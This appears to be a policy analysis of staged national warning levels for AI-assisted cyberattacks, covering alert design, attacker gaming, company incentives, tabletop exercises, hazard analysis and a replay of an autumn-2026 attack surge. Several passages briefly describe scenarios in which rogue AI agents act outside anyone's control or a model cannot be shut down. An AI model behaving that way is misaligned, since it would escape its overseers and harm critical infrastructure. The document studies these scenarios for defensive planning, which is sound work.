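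**Every alert should include an action.** *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal patients that gave nurses no action to take. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, staff overrode 60% of the alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, most often because they planned to measure it again. The alert could have offered that sensible response as an action. Requests such as "Check whether you use this software and tell us by noon" should also count as actions. Otherwise, the agency would have to stay silent about a new kind of attack until somebody knew how to stop it.

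Each alert should have an expiry date, so that officials must justify keeping it. This corrects the worst fault of the colour-coded system. But the danger may outlast the date, and an overworked agency may let an alert lapse by accident, so the lead should have to record a decision before each expiry. Detection should continue after the alert ends, because old detection rules can still catch incidents. Ten of the 42 incidents that Teuwen and Zambon studied came to light only through rules that nobody had updated for more than two years.

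**The threshold for leaving a level should be lower than the threshold for entering it.** The illustrative plan does this so that alerts do not repeatedly stop and start, but the same conditions can then produce different warning levels. Attacks at 1.5 times the baseline rate would not start a level 2 alert but would keep an existing one going. Responders could spend weeks on extra shifts in conditions that did not justify an alert a month earlier, so the agency should tell them why the alert is still in force.

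A limit on the number of alerts forces an agency to choose which ones to send, but the agency may reach the limit during a real crisis. Melvin and Nguyen propose a version for phones that limits alerts per minute and blocks duplicates. Extreme alerts do not need the usual minimum score, but in the published algorithm the limit still applies to them, so a burst of minor alerts could block an extreme one. They switched off alert sending in their tests, so the rule remains untried.

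For AI, a cap on the number of warnings makes sense only at level 1, and reaching it should trigger a review rather than block further warnings. If the cap were six a year, for example, the agency could still issue a seventh level 1 warning but would have to re-examine its entry rule.

The case is strongest for expiry dates and required actions, because each addresses a fault that made the colour-coded system less useful. Grouping alerts has good support from security centres, but mostly as a way to reduce workload. The case for a cap is the weakest.

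### Attackers who respond to warnings

Unlike heat, attackers can read a public warning and adapt to it. If the illustrative plan's exact figures were public, a group behind most of the attacks could pause for two weeks, let the alert end and start again. It could also create false alarms. In the earlier example of 5,000 organisations that normally report 20 intrusions a week, 20 extra minor intrusions a week for two weeks would be enough to start level 2. The group could exhaust responders with little effort by repeating this a few times.

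Agencies can make warning triggers harder to exploit by publishing the warning level and advice but sharing the exact thresholds and detection methods only with responders. Teuwen and Zambon similarly point out that an attacker who knows the exceptions to a detection rule may be able to use them to avoid detection. In 2005, the US government advised transit systems to vary their security measures so that nobody could predict them, according to Fox News' *Fast Facts* (2015). Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the agency followed its own rules, but a court or parliamentary committee could check in private.

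Warnings that deter attackers also make a plan look less accurate. Suppose 62% of a system's warnings correctly detect an attacker (a PPV of 62%), but half of those attackers give up after reading the warning. Only about 31% of warnings would then precede an attack. Reviewers need to look for abandoned preparations as well as completed attacks before they call a warning false.

### Companies with something to lose

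An AI company that reports a danger may lose sales, face lawsuits or have to withdraw a product, whereas a weather service loses no customers when it forecasts a heatwave. In June 2026, Anthropic lost access to two of its own models for 19 days after Amazon's researchers identified a risk. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a warning about their own products might be very expensive.

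The cost–loss rule shows why a company's interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose a warning would cost a developer £5 million in sales and prevent £100 million of harm, of which the developer itself would bear £4 million. For society as a whole, the warning is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds 5%. For the developer alone, the threshold is 5 / 4, or 125%, so issuing the warning would lose it money even if harm were certain. If a court could also make the developer pay £50 million for hiding the danger, its potential loss would rise to £54 million and its threshold would fall to about 9%.

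Liability can also encourage too many warnings. Melvin and Nguyen suggest that emergency alerts have often covered needlessly wide areas partly because senders wanted to manage their liability. A developer that feared lawsuits might report every odd result and leave the agency to find the serious ones.

Reporting and warning are better kept separate. Developers would have to report specified facts by a deadline, and the cyber agency would decide whether those facts justified a higher alert level. The law could protect developers who report honestly without excusing any negligence that led to the incident. The agency should name the company only when customers need to know which product to stop using.

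### Whether to publish AI warning levels

Public warnings reach people who are missing from official contact lists. They can also arrive faster than warnings sent through official channels, as the police chief in Portland found. Private warnings give large, well-connected companies time to prepare while smaller ones remain exposed, and recipients could trade on what they know about an AI company. Publishing warnings also lets outsiders compare them with what happened, which makes it harder for a government to raise the warning level for political reasons.

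The main argument against publishing warnings is that they can help attackers, especially when a weakness has no fix yet. Most people also cannot do much about a general risk of AI-assisted attacks. Under the colour-coded system, the government published a level that hardly changed and came with little useful advice. A public alert can also frighten customers away from safe products.

Publishing level 2 and 3 warnings seems better than keeping them secret. Attacks are usually under way by then, and potential victims may not know about them, though the attackers do. The warning should name the sectors at risk, the actions to take and the expiry date. The agency could briefly withhold technical details while developers prepare a fix, but it should still tell people how to protect themselves.

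Whether to announce Level 1 publicly is harder to decide because the evidence is weaker and there may be no attack to warn about. If the agency published the advice immediately but announced the level only after it ended, small organisations would get most of the benefit without the country being on permanent low-level alert. For every level, the agency should later publish why it issued the warning and what followed, even if nothing did. The 2009 task force recommended such debriefings for terrorism alerts because people who hear only that a threat has passed cannot tell a prevented attack from a false alarm.

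## Testing an AI warning plan

Even with every threshold, deadline and phone number in place, an agency would still need to test whether the illustrative plan works. It can run an exercise, in which responders act out an invented emergency. It can replay a past event, using only the evidence available on each day, to see when the triggers would have fired. Or it can introduce the plan in some sectors or regions before others and compare the results.

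| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Whether responders know their roles, can reach each other and have the powers they need | Whether the plan reduces harm |
| Replay | Whether and when the triggers would have fired | Whether anyone would have acted on the warning |
| Staggered introduction | Whether harm fell where the plan was in force | An effect on disasters that hardly ever happen |

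### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

The US cyber agency, CISA, held an early exercise with AI companies in June 2024. It lasted four hours and included Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA learned whom to contact at the companies, a modest but useful result.

RAND ran a more dramatic scenario with four groups, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions with 11 to 14 players each. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places and analysts filled the rest. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were behind the attack.

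The players could not agree on a response until they knew who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Players in every group doubted that the government could shut down connected vehicles, robots and infrastructure controls on a wide scale, so they wanted to know whether it could shut down only the riskiest ones.

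RAND's European arm, the UK's AISI and the Canadian institute Mila held three more exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played the cabinet of a government that had backed FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. An equally capable open-weight model then appeared, and the cabinet lost whatever leverage it had over the first developer. Without agreed triggers, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

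RAND's exercises are probably the most direct support so far for staged triggers in AI, but that support rests on what players said they lacked. RAND could test whether the triggers speed up responses by giving half of its future groups a written set of warning levels and comparing how long each half takes to act.

Other rehearsals are harder to learn from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulated loss of control at an AI lab, with players in US government roles. AI companies are rehearsing too, according to Curi's October report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) says leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere are preparing for the political backlash after a disaster, most likely a cyberattack.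 The companies do not appear to have published their scenarios or lessons, so a hospital regulator cannot tell what a developer would do in the first hour. Even RAND's account of its US exercises gives themes from the notes but does not record how long each decision took.

The RAND exercises also gathered senior people around a table, whereas the illustrative plan depends on whether a duty manager answers the phone at 11pm on a Saturday. An unannounced call would test that with little effort. Even if all 20 responders on a list answer one test call, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

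### Finding scenarios through hazard analysis

Exercise designers tend to invent dramatic attacks rather than mundane failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes a more orderly source of scenarios. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-stage method that engineers use in aviation and other dangerous industries. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that lead to them. Second, they map who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. Third, they ask how each instruction could become unsafe. Finally, they work out what might cause that.

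An instruction can be unsafe because someone fails to give it, gives it when it would do harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force for too long or not long enough. The table applies these categories to the illustrative plan's order to restrict a model at level 3.

| Fault | Scenario for an exercise |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | The duty officer waits for proof that AI was involved, and the proof arrives on Monday |
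| The order does harm | A software fault looks like an attack, and the order cuts off a model that hospitals are using |
| Wrong time or order | The developer blocks the attackers' accounts before investigators have copied the evidence |
| Wrong duration | The order lapses after 72 hours while the attack continues, because the official who should renew it is on a flight |

Google tried using STPA to assess the reliability of its own services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The method does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so planners still have to choose which ones to rehearse.

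### Replaying the autumn of 2026

AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, and enough dated evidence exists to test the illustrative plan on them. The table shows when each level could have begun.

| | Level 1 | Level 2, on data an agency held | Level 2, on public evidence | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Late July | 14 October, if investigators had confirmed AI's role in enough cases | 30 October | Not reached |
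| United Kingdom | Late July | Some time between September and 24 November | 24 November | Not reached |
| United States | Late July | Unknown | 13 November | Not reached |

Level 1 requires evidence that a new attack capability will be widely available within 90 days. In July, AISI's figures implied that open-weight models could reach that point between August and November, and the Five Eyes had already warned of change within months. This evidence was enough to justify installing fixes early, but it was not clear-cut, because Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models in tests that month.

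A level 1 warning that began on 31 July would have looked wrong for weeks. As Martin reported, there was still no sign of a matching rise in attacks on 22 September. The warning would have expired on 29 October, and an official reviewing it in September might well have planned to let it lapse.

By 8 October there was a reason to renew it. In August, someone released Artex on GitHub, a free program that turns any large language model into a hacking tool. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex's developer acknowledged on 8 October that malicious users had abused it.

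Japan has the best figures for level 2. Companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (2026) says the regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. The total from 1 April to 16 October was 2,094, so 1,264 reports came in the 183 days before October. That period is almost exactly the 26 weeks that the illustrative plan uses as its baseline.

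baseline = 1,264 / 183 × 7 ≈ 48 reports a week

October = 830 / 16 × 7 ≈ 363 reports a week

The October rate was about 7.5 times the baseline. September had 303 reports, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), or about 71 a week. That was 1.6 times the average for the previous five months, too low to start an alert.

If October's reports arrived fairly evenly, the numbers passed the level 2 test on 14 October. The public learned of them on 30 October, the date of *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026). The regulator had never released such statistics before. Politicians had noticed the problem sooner. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 12 October, in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, that the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space". The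 trigger would therefore have been no faster than the news, but it would have had the advantage of coming with tasks and deadlines.

Britain has no public count to test. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks to come. However, Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in attackers exploiting weaknesses to match the surge in weaknesses discovered. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Anyone relying on public statements would have reached level 2 up to 12 weeks after the rise began.

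In the United States, the FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November. According to the text, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), malicious use had begun by August, and the victims were in finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors. The alert gives no weekly count, so officials would have had to raise the level on their own judgement. The next notice, FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came on 5 December and, under the illustrative plan, would have updated an alert that was 22 days old.

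None of these accounts describes an AI-assisted attack that killed someone or stopped an essential service for a day, so level 3 stays unused. A duty officer could easily have declared level 3 by mistake, because US aviation authorities halted flights nationwide for hours on the day of the FBI's November alert, and Microsoft's office software had failed the day before. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the outages to Artex.

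### How many of the breaches involved AI

The level 2 rule counts only confirmed AI-assisted intrusions, but the Japanese dates assume that every case of unauthorised access the regulator counted was one. That is certainly too generous. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has published what share did.

If investigators had confirmed AI's role in just 3% of October's reports, they would have had about 11 cases, enough to reach the rule's minimum of ten a week. Without any investigation, there would have been no confirmed cases and the alert would never have begun. The trigger therefore depends partly on how hard people investigate, which is a flaw in the illustrative plan. Officials could reduce this dependence by counting probable cases as well as confirmed ones.

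The distinction between AI-assisted and other attacks may not stay useful for long. A white paper from the Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that policymakers can mostly assume attackers use AI, and should ask how much it adds and what harm results. If so, counting AI-assisted attacks will soon be nearly the same as counting all attacks. A better trigger might then be how quickly intruders take control or how many victims each campaign reaches.

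Counts of the same surge also differ widely. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 incidents for the whole of October, a 138% rise from September but less than a quarter of the regulator's figure for half the month. Triggers set as multiples of a baseline are more reliable than fixed numbers when the source changes, provided that officials take the baseline and the new count from the same source.

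One attack can also produce many reports. On 13 November, attackers breached a Japanese marketing-data service, and about 2,200 of its business customers lost data, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each customer had filed a report, this attack alone would have produced more reports than were filed from April to mid-October. The plan should base its trigger on the number of separate attacks and use the number of victims to decide how much help to send.

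### What an earlier warning could have changed

The July warning would have given organisations about two months to fix basic faults before October. That could have helped a good deal, because the NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But organisations that had left old passwords exposed for years might have ignored another request to change them.

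A Japanese alert on 14 October would have come 30 days before the FBI described Artex to defenders. The agency could have shared detection advice in that time, and Martin reports that these tools are noisy and easy to detect. The first victims would have gained nothing, since some intruders went from choosing a target to controlling its systems in under three hours. Experts quoted in News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* blamed the spread of damage on slow decisions inside organisations, which supports giving each duty manager the authority to act.

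The replay also shows that the illustrative plan is missing a responder, because it gives no task to GitHub, which hosted Artex. No single AI developer could have stopped the program, since it works with any language model. Artex's developer removed it in October, but copies and a commercial version continued to circulate. Removing it in August might have slowed the spread, though GitHub would have needed a reason to single it out at the time.

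Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because whoever runs the replay already knows that Artex mattered and that the attacks came in October. The illustrative plan was also written after the surge, so its success in October proves little. A fairer replay would give the evidence one day at a time to people who do not know the outcome, and would include quiet months to test for false alarms. Better still, an agency could commit to thresholds now and score them against the coming year.

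### Introducing the plan in stages

To show that a plan reduces harm, an agency needs a comparison group, which exercises and replays don't provide. Most governments would have to introduce a full plan in stages, so they could draw lots to decide which sectors or regions go first, as researchers did with heat warnings in Ningbo. Nobody should withhold an emergency warning for the sake of a trial, so the comparison should cover only routine work and the lower warning levels.

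Better detection could make a useful plan look harmful. Suppose two groups of hospitals would each suffer 100 intrusions without the plan. In the first group, the plan prevents 25 intrusions, and its weekly record searches find 60 of the remaining 75 (80%). The second group, which doesn't have the plan, finds 40 of its 100. The first group then reports 50% more intrusions, although it suffered fewer. Evaluators can avoid this by giving both groups the same monitoring before the trial begins.

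Attackers can make a warning plan look more effective than it is by moving to easier targets. If two groups normally suffer ten attacks each and the plan drives four from one group to the other, the counts become 6 and 14. The protected group then has 57% fewer attacks than the other, although the total is still 20. Evaluators therefore need to track the total as well as the difference between groups. Regions are especially poor comparison groups because an attack on one cloud provider can hit all of them at once.

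### Why disasters are too rare to count

Heat researchers can study deaths because heat kills many people every summer. An AI plan exists partly to prevent events that may never have happened before. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need roughly:

1/E₁ + 1/E₂ = (ln R / 2.8)²

E₁ is the expected number of events without the plan, E₂ is the expected number with it, and R is the rate with the plan divided by the rate without it. If the plan prevents a quarter of emergencies, R is 0.75, and evaluators need about 221 emergencies in the group without the plan and 166 in the group with it. In a country that would have two emergencies a year without the plan, one in each group, the trial would take about 221 years.

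A long period without an emergency also proves little. After five such years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months, at the same one-sided 95% limit.

Ordinary intrusions are far easier to study. With ten a week in the group without the plan, the same calculation gives a trial length of 22 weeks, though a real trial would take longer because attacks come in clusters. Evaluators would have to assume that a plan that prevents ordinary intrusions also helps against the worst ones. That assumption is plausible for backups and security fixes, but evaluators would learn almost nothing about how the plan handles stolen weights or a model that its developer cannot shut down. For those, agencies will have to rely on exercises, near misses and hazard analysis.

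### Records to keep from the first day

Many cities cannot evaluate their heat plans because they kept no early records. An AI warning plan can avoid this problem if someone starts collecting six kinds of record when the plan begins, or preferably earlier.

| Record | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from signal to warning | From the moment the data met the trigger to the moment the warning went out | Starting the clock when an official first noticed |
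| Time from warning to action | The median, the slowest time and the number who never acted | An average that leaves out those who never replied |
| Missed events | Serious attacks with no warning in force, including cases from police, insurers and hospitals | Looking only at the agency's own reports |
| False alarms | Warnings with no attack or abandoned preparation within a period fixed in advance | Counting a deterred attack as a false alarm |
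| Actions completed | Spot checks, such as asking a hospital to restore a backup | Relying on responders' own reports |
| Harm avoided | Losses at similar organisations that had and had not acted before the same attack | Careful organisations may be safer for other reasons |

Harm avoided is always an estimate, so agencies should publish it as a range. The other five are mostly matters of fact, but the lead agency benefits if they look good, so an auditor should check a sample.

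Agencies should also save a dated copy of the evidence each day, because later corrections can overwrite the records officials had at the time. For Japan, these copies would show how many reports the regulator had received by 7 October and whether an alert on 14 October was possible.
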